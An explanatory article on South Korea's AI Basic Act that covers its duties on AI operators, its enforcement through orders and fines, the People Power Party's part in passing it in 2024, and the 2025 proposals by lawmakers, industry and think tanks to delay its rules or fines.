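# The People Power Party, South Korea's AI Basic Act and the proposals to delay its rules

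## What the AI Basic Act requires and where the People Power Party stood

The AI Basic Act is South Korea's general law on artificial intelligence. It is formally a framework act on developing AI and laying a foundation for trust in it, so some English-language sources call it the AI Framework Act. The National Assembly, the country's parliament, passed it on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act promotes the AI industry and places duties on companies that supply AI. The People Power Party (PPP), the country's main conservative party, was in government when the Act passed and in opposition when it took effect. Between those dates, lawmakers, companies and officials argued over whether to postpone the duties, or the fines for breaking them.

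Most of the Act is about promoting AI. The Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) lists 17 articles in the chapter on technology and industry, covering matters such as training data, data centres and support for small firms. The duties on companies take up six articles, 31 to 36. The Act is short. 양 (2025), in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, counts 43 articles on 13 pages, compared with 113 articles on 144 pages for the European Union's AI Act. Much of the detail is in the Enforcement Decree, a presidential decree that the government can change without a vote of the Assembly. The Ministry of Science and ICT (the Science Ministry) administers both the Act and the decree.

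### Who has to comply

The duties fall on the "AI business operator", a single category for firms that develop and supply AI and firms that offer products or services using it. A "user" is anyone who receives the product or service, and users have no duties. In *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, Park (2026) gives the example of a hiring tool that one company develops, a second resells and a third uses to choose among job applicants. Under the Science Ministry's interpretation, the developer and the reseller are operators, while the hiring company is a user. The hiring company therefore owes the applicants nothing under these articles, and is the party that the operators must protect. Park, a law professor at Seoul National University who also holds a post at the president's AI strategy council, considers this a serious flaw. Far fewer companies have duties than use AI, which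 matters for the argument about delay.

The Act also covers foreign companies if their activities affect the Korean market or users in Korea. It exempts AI for national defence or security.

The heavier duties apply only to "high-impact AI". A system falls into this class if it may seriously affect, or endanger, human life, physical safety or basic rights, and if its use is in one of the fields that the Act lists. The English translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) gives the fields as follows:

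- energy supply
- production of drinking water
- health care services
- medical devices
- nuclear materials and facilities
- biometric analysis for criminal investigations or arrests
- judgments that weigh heavily on a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan decisions
- transport
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as eligibility for a service
- assessment of pupils from early childhood to secondary education
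- any further field that a presidential decree adds

The statute's list is broad, but the ministry's guidelines of January 2026 made it much narrower, chiefly by leaving out most systems in which a person makes the final decision. Hiring software, for instance, counts only when it is fully automated. Park reports the ministry's view that few current systems qualify, apart from self-driving cars at Level 4 or above, which can drive without a human ready to take over. The ministry did not publish its draft decree and guidelines until 17 September 2025, so anyone who argued for or against delay before then had only the statute's broad list to consult.

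### The duties, article by article

Article 31 affects the most companies, because it covers generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video) as well as high-impact AI. Its first paragraph requires operators to tell users in advance that a product or service runs on such AI. According to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a briefing by a Korean law firm, a notice in the contract, in the terms of service or on the screen is enough. The second paragraph requires operators to mark the output of generative AI as such. The third applies to AI-generated sound, images and video that people could mistake for the real thing, and requires that users be able to recognise clearly that an AI system made them. An artistic work may carry this notice in a way that does not spoil the work.

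The Enforcement Decree allows ordinary output to carry a watermark that only a machine can read, but requires a deepfake to have a label that people can recognise. It also waives some or all of the duties where the use of AI is obvious or purely internal. Park attributes the overlap between the second and third paragraphs to a drafting error. He sees a larger gap in that the Act does not cover a person who makes a deepfake with somebody else's tool, because that person is a user.

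Article 32 requires operators of very large AI systems to identify, assess and reduce risks over the system's whole life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the ministry. The statute leaves the computing threshold to the decree, which sets it at 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training. Under the decree, the article applies only if the system also uses state-of-the-art technology and poses risks that could broadly and seriously affect life, safety or basic rights. When Park wrote in 2026, no Korean model had reached the computing threshold, so these duties did not yet apply to Korean developers. He thought that only a few American models had reached it, such as recent versions of GPT and Grok.

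Before supplying AI, an operator must review whether it is high-impact (Article 33). An operator who is unsure can ask the ministry to confirm, and the ministry may consult a committee of specialists before it answers.

If the system does qualify, Article 34 requires the operator to:

- draw up and run a risk management plan
- prepare a plan for explaining the system's results, the main criteria behind them and the training data in outline, as far as this is technically feasible
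- run a plan to protect users
- assign people to manage and oversee the system
- keep documents that show all this, which the decree requires for five years

The president's AI council can add to the list. Operators must also publish the main points at their premises or on their website, but may leave out trade secrets. An operator who has already taken equivalent measures, as defined in the decree, counts as having complied. The decree applies this to digital medical products, nuclear facilities, self-driving cars and self-navigating ships, whose makers are treated as having met some or all of the Article 34 duties if they obey their own sector's laws.

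Under Article 35, which is less strict, an operator "shall endeavor" to assess in advance how a high-impact system will affect people's basic rights. Operators have a commercial incentive to do so, because public bodies must give priority to products that have been assessed.

Article 36 concerns foreign operators with no address or place of business in South Korea. They must appoint a domestic agent if they pass any one of these thresholds:

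- total revenue of 1 trillion won in the previous year (about $660 million, on the conversion in the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*)
- revenue from AI services of 10 billion won in the previous year
- an average of one million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of the previous year

A company previously fined for disobeying a ministry order also has this duty. The agent files the Article 32 safety results, applies for confirmation under Article 33 and supports the operator's compliance with Article 34. According to Chambers and Partners, a publisher of legal guides, the law treats an agent's breach of the rules as the foreign company's own.

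### Orders and fines

The maximum administrative (non-criminal) fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The EU's AI Act, by comparison, allows fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover for the worst breaches. Breaching most of the duties in the South Korean act does not lead directly to a fine. *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, lists three grounds for a fine under Article 43: failing to give users advance notice, failing to appoint a domestic agent, and disobeying an order from the ministry.

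The ministry enforces the Act's other requirements through Article 40, which lets it open an investigation when it discovers a possible breach or receives a report or complaint. Its officials may inspect premises, examine business records and demand data. If they confirm a breach, the ministry can order the operator to stop or correct it. The ministry can impose a fine only if the operator ignores the order.

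| Article | Duty | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 31(1) | Advance notice to users | Fine |
| 31(2) and (3) | Labelling of AI output | Order, then a fine for disobeying it |
| 32 | Safety measures for the largest systems | Order, then a fine for disobeying it |
| 33 | Checking whether a system is high-impact | No separate sanction |
| 34 | Measures for high-impact AI | Order, then a fine for disobeying it |
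| 35 | Impact assessment | No separate sanction |
| 36 | Domestic agent | Fine |

The published summaries differ on some details of enforcement. The table follows the Future of Privacy Forum, whose list of what the ministry can investigate leaves out Articles 33 and 35. Shin & Kim applies the corrective order to all of Articles 33 to 35. The narrower version seems more plausible, at least for Article 35, because that article only requires operators to make an effort, and a failure to do so is hard to correct by order. An operator who skipped the Article 33 check on a system that turned out to be high-impact would probably be in breach of Article 34 anyway. Of the three summaries, only the one by Cooley, an American law firm, includes refusing a government inspection among the breaches that carry a fine.

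A proposal's effect therefore depends on what it would postpone. If the Assembly defers Article 34, operators don't have to take the high-impact measures, and the ministry has nothing to investigate. If the government only holds back fines, the duty remains, and an operator that ignores it breaks the law but isn't fined for now. The ministry could also still investigate and issue orders on labelling and high-impact AI, so a pause on fines alone would change little in those areas. The ministry's grace period for 2026 covers investigations as well, apart from exceptional cases.

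### How a bill gets through the Assembly

Changing the duties themselves requires an amending bill. The government can introduce one, as can a member of the Assembly with the support of nine colleagues. Ministries often prefer to have a member do it, because a member's bill avoids the public notice and regulatory impact assessment required for a government bill. Park cites OECD figures showing that the executive initiated only 6% of laws. A member's name on a bill is therefore weak evidence of what the member's party wants, since the idea may equally have come from the member or a ministry.

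A bill on the AI Basic Act goes to the Science and ICT Committee, which also handles broadcasting. A subcommittee reviews it first, often together with other bills on the same subject. If the members agree on a common version, the committee sets the individual bills aside and proposes a single text in its chair's name, known as a committee alternative. The Legislation and Judiciary Committee then checks the wording and consistency with other laws. Finally, the plenary votes on the bill, which passes with a majority of those present if more than half of all members attend. The president has 15 days to promulgate the law or send it back, and the Assembly can override a veto with two-thirds of those present.

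A subcommittee approved the combined text of an earlier AI bill on 14 February 2023, but civic groups and the National Human Rights Commission objected. The bill lapsed in May 2024, as all pending bills do when the Assembly's four-year term ends. In the next term, the Science and ICT Committee merged 19 bills into one on 26 November 2024. The Legislation and Judiciary Committee passed the merged bill on 17 December, and the plenary did so on 26 December. The chair of the Legislation and Judiciary Committee argued that the Assembly should pass the law first and fix any unfinished parts by amendment.

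### From government to opposition

The PPP had governed since Yoon Suk Yeol became president in May 2022, but it never had a majority in the Assembly. At the general election of 10 April 2024, it won 108 of the 300 seats and its main rival, the Democratic Party, won 175, counting each party's allied list for the proportional seats. The PPP needed opposition votes to pass any law, but the president could veto laws it opposed, and its 108 members could sustain a veto if they voted together. In practice, an ordinary law needed support from both sides, or at least no strong objection from either.

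On 3 December 2024, a week after the committee had merged the AI bills, Yoon declared martial law. Within hours the Assembly voted 190 to 0 to lift it, with 18 PPP members in favour. Most of the party boycotted a first impeachment vote on 7 December, which failed for lack of a quorum. A second succeeded on 14 December by 204 votes to 85. The other parties and independents held only 192 seats, so at least 12 PPP members must have voted to impeach. Yoon's powers passed to the prime minister as acting president, and the PPP formally remained the governing party. On 26 December the plenary passed the AI Basic Act with what Choi's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* calls "overwhelming bipartisan support". The Act was promulgated on 21 January 2025.

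The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office on 4 April 2025. Lee Jae-myung of the Democratic Party, which held the most seats in the Assembly, won the presidential election of 3 June and took office the next day. The PPP went into opposition with 107 seats, after one of its members left for the Democratic Party in May. It no longer controlled the Science Ministry, and therefore the Enforcement Decree, and it no longer had a president who could veto bills.

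The PPP and other conservatives were also a minority on the Science and ICT Committee. By Park's count, 12 of its 20 members on 1 March 2026 came from progressive parties, including 11 from the Democratic Party, and 8 came from conservative parties. AI was not the committee's main business. It also handles broadcasting, and control of the public broadcasters is among the most bitterly partisan subjects in South Korean politics. When the committee formed in June 2024, 11 of its members were former journalists and only 3 had a background in science or technology. A conservative member could introduce a bill to delay the Act at any time, but would need Democratic or other progressive votes to get it out of committee.

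## The party's part in the 2024 law

The Assembly enacted the AI Basic Act as a committee alternative, bill no. 2206772, proposed in the name of the Science and ICT Committee's chair, Choi Min-hee of the Democratic Party. The PPP "co-sponsored" the law only in the sense that its members had sponsored some of the 19 bills that the committee merged.

Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024) sorts the 19 bills by sponsor. Five came from PPP members: Jeong Jeom-sik, Ahn Cheol-soo, Kim Sung-won, Bae Jun-young and Jeong Hee-yong. Twelve came from the opposition, eleven from Democratic Party members and one from Lee Hae-min of the smaller Rebuilding Korea Party. The law firm attributes the other two to both sides jointly, under the names of Cho Seoung-lae of the Democratic Party and Lee In-seon of the PPP.

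Assembly bill numbers support part of this count. On 31 October 2024, the progressive lawyers' association Minbyun and three other civic groups published *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서*, an opinion that lists 11 pending AI bills by number. All 11 sponsors are on Shin & Kim's list, four from the PPP and seven from the Democratic Party. Ahn's bill has the lowest number of the 11, so a PPP member filed first. Lee & Ko's *Latest Legislative Trends in Korea Regarding AI* (2024), a briefing by another law firm, also counts 11 bills as of 28 October. The other eight bills on Shin & Kim's list probably reached the Assembly in the few weeks before the merger.

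### The party's own bill

At a workshop on 30 and 31 May 2024, the PPP chose 31 bills as its first priorities for the new Assembly. They included one of the five PPP bills, an AI framework act, according to the *Political Newsletter* (2024) of GR Korea, a government-relations consultancy. The bill aimed to set up a national AI plan and committee to promote the industry, and to detect high risks early and give notice of them. The Democratic Party's digital priorities were online platforms and consumer protection in e-commerce.

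On 17 June the PPP filed Jeong Jeom-sik's AI bill "as a party resolution", the newspaper Asia Economy reported in *The Democratic Party Proposes Party Bill to Foster Future Industries*, whose English headline names the wrong party. But in *Proposal of National Assembly Act and Others*, the newspaper described a package on the low birth rate, filed three days later with all 108 PPP members taking part, as the PPP's first party bill. Still, the workshop list and the 17 June filing both indicate that the party as a body backed Jeong's bill. The other four bills appear to have been their sponsors' own initiatives.

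### How the two parties' bills compared

The Science and ICT Committee held a public hearing on the bills on 24 September 2024. The Korea Times' *First public hearing on AI law held in National Assembly* describes the PPP as putting industrial promotion first and the Democratic Party as more concerned with safety rules. This contrast is much weaker in the bills themselves. Lee & Ko found the same kinds of support for industry across the 11 bills, including help with research, technical standards, training data and start-ups. The table shows where the bills differed, based on comparisons by the law firm and the civic groups.

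| Provision | PPP bills (4) | Democratic bills (7) | AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on some kinds of AI | None | Kwon Chil-seung | No |
| Standard list of measures for high-risk AI | Ahn, Jeong, Bae | Cho In-chul, Min Hyung-bae, Han Min-soo, Lee Hoon-gi, Kim Woo-young | Yes (Article 34) |
| Risk management for models above a computing threshold | Jeong | None | Yes (Article 32) |
| Impact assessment | None | Lee Hoon-gi | Yes, as a duty to make an effort (Article 35) |
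| AI safety institute | Ahn, Jeong | None | Yes |
| "Allow first, regulate later" | Kim Sung-won | Kim Woo-young | No |
| Penalty for breaching the high-risk duties | None | None | Yes, after an order |

The strictest proposals came from two of the seven Democratic members who introduced bills. Kwon's bill would have banned AI that seriously threatened human dignity or peace, with the government deciding by decree which systems these were. It allowed exceptions, for example to search for missing people or prevent a terrorist attack. Hwang Hee's bill would have given users of high-risk AI the right to demand an explanation and to object to or refuse the service. It would also have set separate duties for developers and for businesses that used AI to provide a service. Most of the other Democratic bills were close to the PPP's.

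The PPP's bills also varied. Kim Sung-won's was the most permissive, and its list of high-risk fields left out transport and decisions by public bodies. Jeong's, the party bill, was the only one of the 11 with safety duties for the largest generative models, and these were essentially the duties in Article 32 of the Act. The Act's Korean title is also the same as that of Jeong's bill, with the word for "framework" added. The party therefore contributed one of the Act's main safety duties, as well as support for industry.

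The 11 bills hardly differed on penalties. None included a penalty for operators who ignored the high-risk duties, though three Democratic bills let the minister recommend compliance. Kwon's bill had penalties for breaking its ban. The other penal clauses covered side issues, such as officials leaking secrets or outsiders misusing the name of the planned AI policy centre.

### The bargain

The terms of the 2024 law, including its regulation of risky AI, go back to the failed attempt in the previous Assembly. In February 2023, a subcommittee approved a text that merged seven bills. According to Park's earlier paper, *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023), the text's main duties fell on operators of AI in "high-risk" domains, who had to notify users and take measures to make the system safe and trustworthy. The domains were much the same as in the later Act.

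Much of the opposition was to the principle of "allow first, regulate later", under which companies could develop and sell new AI freely and the state would restrict it afterwards if necessary. Civic groups campaigned against it, and the National Human Rights Commission recommended deleting it in 2023. The commission also wanted more fields classed as high-risk, rules that applied before products were released, powers to suspend high-risk systems, and human rights impact assessments. Asia Economy's *AI Basic Act and Dangun Law Repeal Bills Also Fail* reports that just one of the bill's seven original sponsors, the Democratic Party's Min Hyung-bae, won a seat in the next Assembly.

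The principle appeared in the National AI Strategy of December 2019, under the Democratic president Moon Jae-in, so it did not originate with the PPP. Park writes that the Science Ministry tried to keep it in the law as a declaration. The civic groups say lawmakers deleted it in the previous Assembly, while Park says they did so during the new Assembly's review of the bills. By October 2024 it had little support left. Only one bill from each party still included it, and the PPP's party bill left it out.

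As companies wanted, the law left out a ban on AI practices such as social scoring. The civic groups had called for a ban like the EU's, arguing that a later one would meet resistance from firms that had already built the systems. According to Asia Economy's *AI Basic Act and Mobile Phone Subsidy Law Abolition Bill*, the ban was omitted because industry feared excessive regulation. Only one of the 11 October bills had contained a ban, so leaving it out was probably a minor concession for the Democratic Party.

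The change from "high-risk" to "high-impact" AI came during the merger. All 11 of the October bills used "high-risk" or a variant of it, and Park traces "high-impact" to a Canadian bill that never became law. It is unclear who asked for the change. The new term did not shorten the list of fields. The Act added the assessment of school pupils, and the civic groups had named assessment in education as one of the gaps in October.

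Enforcement changed the most. In October the civic groups were still complaining that the Science Ministry would say only that penalties needed social consensus. By the end of November the merged text contained the Act's system of investigations, orders and fines. APC (2025), published by an international network of digital-rights groups, lists insufficient penalties among the law's defects, but the fines are more than any of the 11 October bills had provided for breaches of the high-risk duties. The published accounts do not identify who proposed the fines. Their small size looks like a compromise between the civic groups' demands and the ministry's preference for as little regulation as possible, but this is an inference from the outcome.

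### The votes of November and December 2024

The two parties' policy chiefs agreed on the AI bill on 13 November, and the subcommittee passed the merged text on 21 November. The full Science and ICT Committee approved it unanimously on 26 November, according to Yulchon's *The National Assembly Passed the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), so its PPP members did not oppose it at that vote.

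When the Legislation and Judiciary Committee took up the bill on 17 December, three days after Yoon's impeachment, Park Jun-tae, who held one of the PPP's proportional seats, criticised the ministry's investigation power in Article 40. He said the Science and ICT Committee had added the power while merging the bills. Asia Economy's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* quotes him as arguing that "including content not in the original text is not a desirable legislative direction". His claim is plausible, because the bills compared in October contained nothing stronger than a recommendation to comply with the high-risk duties, but one of the eight later bills could have contained such a power.

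Asia Economy reports no reply to Park Jun-tae. Science Minister Yoo Sang-im did answer Kim Yong-min of the Democratic Party, who thought the exemption for defence and security was far too broad and asked whether it could cover tracking lawmakers' locations during martial law. Yoo replied that the framework law should go ahead and that separate legislation could deal with defence. A culture ministry official also asked for a duty to disclose lists of training data. Yoo answered that acting president Han Duck-soo had settled the matter that morning. The committee passed the bill the same day with Article 40 in it. The investigation power came up again in the 2025 debate over delay.

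Asia Economy's *Passage of AI Basic Act and Abolition of Dantong Act* reports that the plenary passed the bill on 26 December with 260 votes in favour, 1 against and 3 abstentions among the 264 members present. The tally isn't broken down by party, but at least 68 of the PPP's 108 members must have voted for the bill, even if all 192 members from outside the party did too. The real number was probably higher, because some of the 36 absentees are likely to have come from other parties. At most four PPP members attended without voting for the bill.

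### Who drove the law

Park gives both parties a secondary role. In his account, the Science Ministry drove the law and accepted regulation because it could not otherwise win over civic groups and progressive lawmakers. The ministry had one of its agencies draft the text and convened four task forces between 2020 and 2023, mostly of lawyers, scholars and other specialists. Lawmakers introduced their bills after that. Park calls the method "logrolling", a trade in which each side accepts some unwanted provisions to get the ones it wants. The ministry put AI promotion and regulation into a single law so that each camp had a reason to vote for it.

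The evidence for the ministry's leading role is strong. Eight of the 11 October bills, from both parties, had nearly identical lists of high-risk measures, which suggests a common draft. Lee & Ko saw little difference in structure from the bills of the previous Assembly. Two successive Science Ministers in the PPP government publicly pressed for passage, and one, Lee Jong-ho, warned in May 2024 that the opportunity would be lost if the Assembly did not act that month. The PPP's party bill also matched the ministry's plans closely, and provided for an AI safety institute that the ministry already intended to open that November. Such overlap is unremarkable for a governing party, but it makes it hard to separate what the PPP wanted from what the ministry wanted.

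The claim that regulation was a concession to win progressive support is harder to establish. Park relies partly on what ministry officials "informally implied", which outsiders cannot check. He also had his own position on the policy, and advised the ministry not to copy the EU's approach when it consulted him in 2021. The timing weakens his claim too, because the PPP filed a bill with duties for high-risk AI and a safety duty for large models in June 2024, months before the two parties reached their agreement. His claim could still hold if the ministry had learned from the failure of the previous bill and wrote the concessions in from the start, knowing that the Democratic Party controlled the Assembly. That is quite possible, and it would explain why the bills were so alike.

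Park also argues that the ministry chose a law covering every industry in order to extend its authority over AI, as it had earlier done with internet services. If so, the ministry had its own reasons to want regulation, whatever the progressives demanded. The investigation power and the fines seem most likely to have been concessions to the progressives, since they appeared late and went beyond the PPP's own bill. The duties seem less likely to have been concessions, because the PPP had put most of them in that bill.

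## The 2025 proposals to delay the rules and the case for them

No PPP member appears to have led a bill in 2025 to postpone the AI Basic Act's duties or fines. The only deferral bill with a known sponsor came from Hwang Jung-a of the Democratic Party. Among PPP members, Kim Gi-hyeon proposed adding a duty to the Act, and Ko Dong-jin proposed exemptions for AI companies in a separate law.

A PPP deferral bill could still exist. On 6 November 2025 the Assembly had 27 AI-related bills pending, about 18 of them follow-ups to the AI Basic Act, going by the figures in The Asia Business Daily's *Despite Pledging an "AI Highway," Support Legislation Stalls*. Hwang's amendment, Kim's and two by Lee Jeong-heon of the Democratic Party account for at most four of those follow-ups. But Hwang's bill drew press coverage from the day she announced it, and a rival PPP bill would probably have drawn some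 too.

### Hwang Jung-a's bill

Hwang proposed her bill on 17 April 2025, thirteen days after the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office. It would have delayed Articles 31 to 35 for three years, according to *Lawmakers propose delaying regulation measures in South Korea AI law* (2025), a summary by the regulatory news service MLex. MLex describes the sponsors as a group of Democratic Party lawmakers. Hwang argued that regulating too early could make the country miss its chance to become an AI power. The bill is probably no. 2209896, because Digital Policy Alert's *Partial amendment to Basic Act on Advancement of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records an amendment with that number on the same day.

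This proposal would have deferred the duties themselves, which goes much further than pausing fines. Until January 2029, companies would not have had to tell users about AI, label its output, or manage the risks of very large or high-impact systems. The current Assembly's term ends in May 2028, so a new Assembly could have extended the deferral or repealed the articles before they applied.

The Act's promotional chapters would have taken effect in January 2026 as planned, along with the articles on domestic agents (36), investigations (40) and fines (43), which come after the deferred articles in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's text. But with Articles 31 to 35 on hold, the ministry would have had little to investigate. The main breach left to fine would have been a foreign company's failure to appoint a domestic agent, and the agent would have had almost no work because its tasks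 relate to Articles 32 to 34.

For three years, then, the Act's main burden would have fallen on foreign companies alone. That would have been awkward for the government, which, Park writes, considered American technology firms' views carefully because of the alliance and possible trade disputes. Leaving Article 36 in force may have been an oversight.

The bill stalled soon after the change of government. Choonsik Yoo's *AI law revision may not proceed quickly* (2025) reported on 9 June that Hwang said the Assembly was unlikely to review it soon, because the new administration had not settled the details of its AI policy. The government then moved towards a milder option. On 18 June, Yoo's *South Korea may delay AI law's fine provision for some time* (2025) reported that the Science Ministry had told the new president's planning team that it might suspend the fines for a time and write the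 decree to give AI development heavy priority. The ministry expected this to have much the same effect as delaying the provision on fines.

At his confirmation hearing on 14 July, Bae Kyung-hoon, the nominee for Science Minister and a former head of LG's AI research institute, went a little further and supported amending the Act itself to suspend the fines, according to Yoo's *South Korea science minister nominee backs delaying AI law's fine provision* (2025). Both proposals applied only to the fines, not to the duties the Act imposes.

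Party conflict also slowed the Science and ICT Committee. Its members fought over the "Three Broadcasting Acts", which concerned control of the public broadcasters, and then over abolishing the Korea Communications Commission. The Asia Business Daily reported that by November some AI bills had been waiting nearly a year, even though both parties wanted to support the industry.

Deadlock can't fully explain why no deferral passed, because the Assembly did amend the AI Basic Act on 31 December 2025. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* lists changes including a wider mandate for the national AI committee, a definition of training data and a legal basis for AI research institutes. MLex's *First amendment to South Korea's AI Basic Act approved* describes the amendment as largely providing a legal basis for initiatives announced after the Act's passage. The Democratic Party and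 its allies could have passed a deferral at the same time. The more likely reason they didn't is that their own government now ran the ministry and could hold back fines without a new law.

Hwang had narrowed her request by then. At the committee's audit of the ministry on 29 October, she asked for ventures and start-ups to get about three years' grace on investigations and fines. She also proposed giving companies time to correct a breach before the ministry fined them. The Act already does roughly this for labelling and high-impact AI, so the change would have mattered mainly for advance notice and domestic agents. Bae, by then minister, replied that he was considering a grace period for investigations and one of more than a year for fines, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Vice Prime Minister Bae Kyunghoon*.

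### What PPP members proposed

Kim Gi-hyeon's bill would have made the Act stricter. Kim and 11 other members introduced it on 17 June 2025, according to Shin & Kim's weekly bill list (2025). It would have added to Article 31, one of the five articles that Hwang wanted to delay, by giving authors and other rights holders a procedure for finding out whether their work had been used to train generative AI. Copyright was probably Kim's main concern, and the bill doesn't show what he thought of the Act's other duties or their timing.

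The amendments from the weeks around the presidential election did not concern timing either, as far as their contents are known. Shin & Kim's list for 26 May to 8 June contains two, both by Lee Jeong-heon. One would have given the national AI committee more say over policy coordination and budgets.

Ko Dong-jin took a different approach to easing regulation, including a regulatory sandbox in his Special Act on the Development of the AI Industry. A sandbox lets companies try out products under temporary exemptions from rules that would otherwise hinder them. Companies normally apply individually, and the authorities decide which rules to lift and on what conditions, whereas a deferral applies to every company at once and ends on a fixed date. A sandbox can also cover older laws, such as those on medical data or transport, which a delay to the AI Basic Act would not affect.

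The Asia Business Daily says only that the sandbox in Ko's bill would exempt the AI industry from regulations or ease them, so it is unclear how much the bill would have eased the AI Basic Act itself. A sandbox covering Articles 31 to 35 could have given some companies the relief that Hwang wanted for all of them, but one covering only other laws would have left the duties due in January 2026 unchanged. The bill was still pending in November 2025, as was a rival bill from Choi Min-hee, the committee's Democratic chair, which focused on financial support and special zones for data centres.

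The two parties disagreed more sharply that autumn over electricity for AI. The PPP wanted to secure it from nuclear power, while the Democratic Party favoured renewable energy and larger grids. Ko also had a bill for the nuclear approach. Kim Dae-sik of the PPP and Kim Jun-hyuk of the Democratic Party jointly sponsored a bill on training AI specialists.

It is unclear whether the PPP took a position on the Act's timetable, either in its programme for the June 2025 presidential election or through a spokesman. The Asia Business Daily's reports on the committee's February hearing and October audit quote no PPP member. Bae's July remark on fines was a reply to a lawmaker who could have been from either party.

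### What companies and experts asked for

Industry asked for a multi-year delay before any lawmaker put one in a bill. On 25 February 2025, a month after the Act was promulgated, the Science and ICT Committee held a public hearing on AI. Park Seong-ho, chairman of the Korea Internet Corporations Association, wanted the promotional provisions to start first and the regulatory ones to follow in phases, after a grace period of two to three years. He argued that South Korea would be the first country to put such a law fully into effect, and that starting with the regulation could burden the whole industry. His remarks appear in The Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*.

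Other critics preferred to amend the Act. In March, 65 experts formed a committee to study changes to its scope, duties and sanctions, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Criticism of the "De Facto Regulation Law"*. The Korean Association for AI and Law published a proposal in December, but Park, who chaired the subcommittee that drafted part of it, says the outcome was vague because the members could not agree.

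The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, also put amendment first. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), published in September, praises the Act's national strategy and most of its industrial policy but objects to nearly all the duties on companies. It recommends that the Assembly:

- remove the mandatory notices and labels in Article 31, because watermarks are fragile and don't address specific harms such as disinformation
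- drop the computing threshold in Article 32 and have the AI safety institute test systems already in use
- replace the paperwork in Articles 33 to 35 with measurable results that each ministry sets for its own sector
- apply Article 36 according to a system's risk, whatever the company's size or nationality

ITIF's recommendations for delay cover only the fines. During a transitional phase of unspecified length, companies that fell short would receive warnings or guidance.

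Hwang cited ITIF in October when she asked for her three-year grace period. The think tank's report strongly supports her case on fines but gives less support on investigations, where it recommends limiting the data that officials can demand. It also does not favour special treatment for small firms, and recommends that the Assembly delete the Act's existing priority for them and support companies of every size.

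The proposals therefore differed a good deal in what they would have postponed:

| Proposal (2025) | What it would put off | For whom | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park Seong-ho, February | The regulatory provisions | All operators | 2 to 3 years |
| Hwang's bill, April | Duties in Articles 31 to 35 | All operators | 3 years |
| Science Ministry, June | Fines | All operators | "Some time" |
| ITIF, September | Fines | All operators | Not specified |
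| Hwang, October | Investigations and fines | Ventures and start-ups | About 3 years |

### Unclear scope and late rules

The most common complaint was that companies could not tell what counted as high-impact AI. Choi Kyung-jin, a law professor at Gachon University and president of the AI law association, told the February hearing that the problem was uncertain terms such as "high-impact" and "significant impact". Park Seong-ho worried that companies could not react quickly if the meaning became clear only through decrees and the ministry's interpretations. *AI 기본법에 따른 혁신과 규제 사이의 방향* (2025), a paper from the Center for Free Enterprise, a free-market think tank, also reports fears that the ministry could apply "high-impact" widely. It adds that companies welcomed the Act for reducing uncertainty about policy, a benefit that a long deferral would have partly undone.

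ITIF traces the problem to the definition of an AI system, which covers software that infers predictions, recommendations or decisions with varying autonomy and adaptability. ITIF says this could include a statistical model in a spreadsheet. The example is a little misleading for the heavier duties, because Article 34 applies only to systems that operate in a listed field and could have serious effects. A lender's spreadsheet that decides who gets a loan might meet those conditions, but the Act has reason to cover such a system.

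The complaint about scope was sound in early 2025, because companies had only the statute's broad list to go on. The clear answer they needed came very late. The Ministry of Science and ICT released its first full set of draft rules on 17 September, though ITIF dates a draft decree to 8 September. The formal comment period on the ministry's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* ran from 12 November to 22 December. According to Park, the ministry issued the final decree on 21 January 2026 and the guidelines on 22 January, the day the duties began.

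At the February hearing, Jang Jun-young, a lawyer at Shin & Kim, called the remaining 11 months a golden time for preparing. Nearly seven of those months passed before the September drafts appeared. This late timing seems the strongest argument for some delay, since a company can hardly build a compliance system around guidelines that appear on the day it has to comply. But it doesn't justify a three-year delay, because a deferral of six months or a year from the date of the final rules would have solved the problem. It is also a weaker argument for Hwang's April bill than for the later requests, because in April the ministry still had time to finish the rules.

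No PPP member is on record using either argument for delay in 2025. Both would have been natural arguments for an opposition party from June onwards, when the Democratic government became responsible for the ministry's lateness.

### The burden on start-ups

Start-ups had fewer people and less money to spend on compliance, and many were not ready. Park cites a December 2025 report by Startup Alliance, a support organisation, in which start-ups complained of an undue burden and admitted they knew little about the Act. The Act's single category of operator made compliance harder because, unlike the EU's AI Act, it doesn't divide duties between developers and deployers. The ministry tried to divide them in its subordinate rules, but Park considers the division vague. A start-up that built a service on another company's model could therefore struggle to tell which duties were its own.

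Companies also feared the investigation power in Article 40. Since a complaint is enough to start an investigation, a competitor could trigger one with a false accusation. At the February hearing, Park Seong-ho acknowledged the ministry's promise to use the power as little as possible and asked the ministry to protect companies' rights. In October, Bae accepted that AI start-ups felt real pressure over investigations.

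Asia Economy reported that Park Jun-tae, a PPP member, objected to this power in December 2024. This was the closest a PPP member came to making this part of the case, but his complaint was about procedure and he didn't ask for a delay.

The evidence of hardship comes mostly from companies and their associations, which had an interest in lighter rules. As the ministry eventually interpreted the Act, most start-ups would face only the notice and labelling duties, and the fines are small. Start-ups' difficulties could justify a grace period for small firms, as Hwang proposed in October, but they are a poor reason for her April bill, which would have given the same three years to the largest Korean and American companies.

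### Lighter regulation abroad

Supporters of delay also argued that South Korea was tightening its rules while its competitors loosened theirs. By the February hearing, Canada's AI bill had lapsed, and President Trump had revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. Later in 2025, Japan passed a law that relied on guidance and had no penalties comparable to South Korea's. Park also mentions Colorado, whose legislature voted in August to postpone the state's AI law from February to June 2026.

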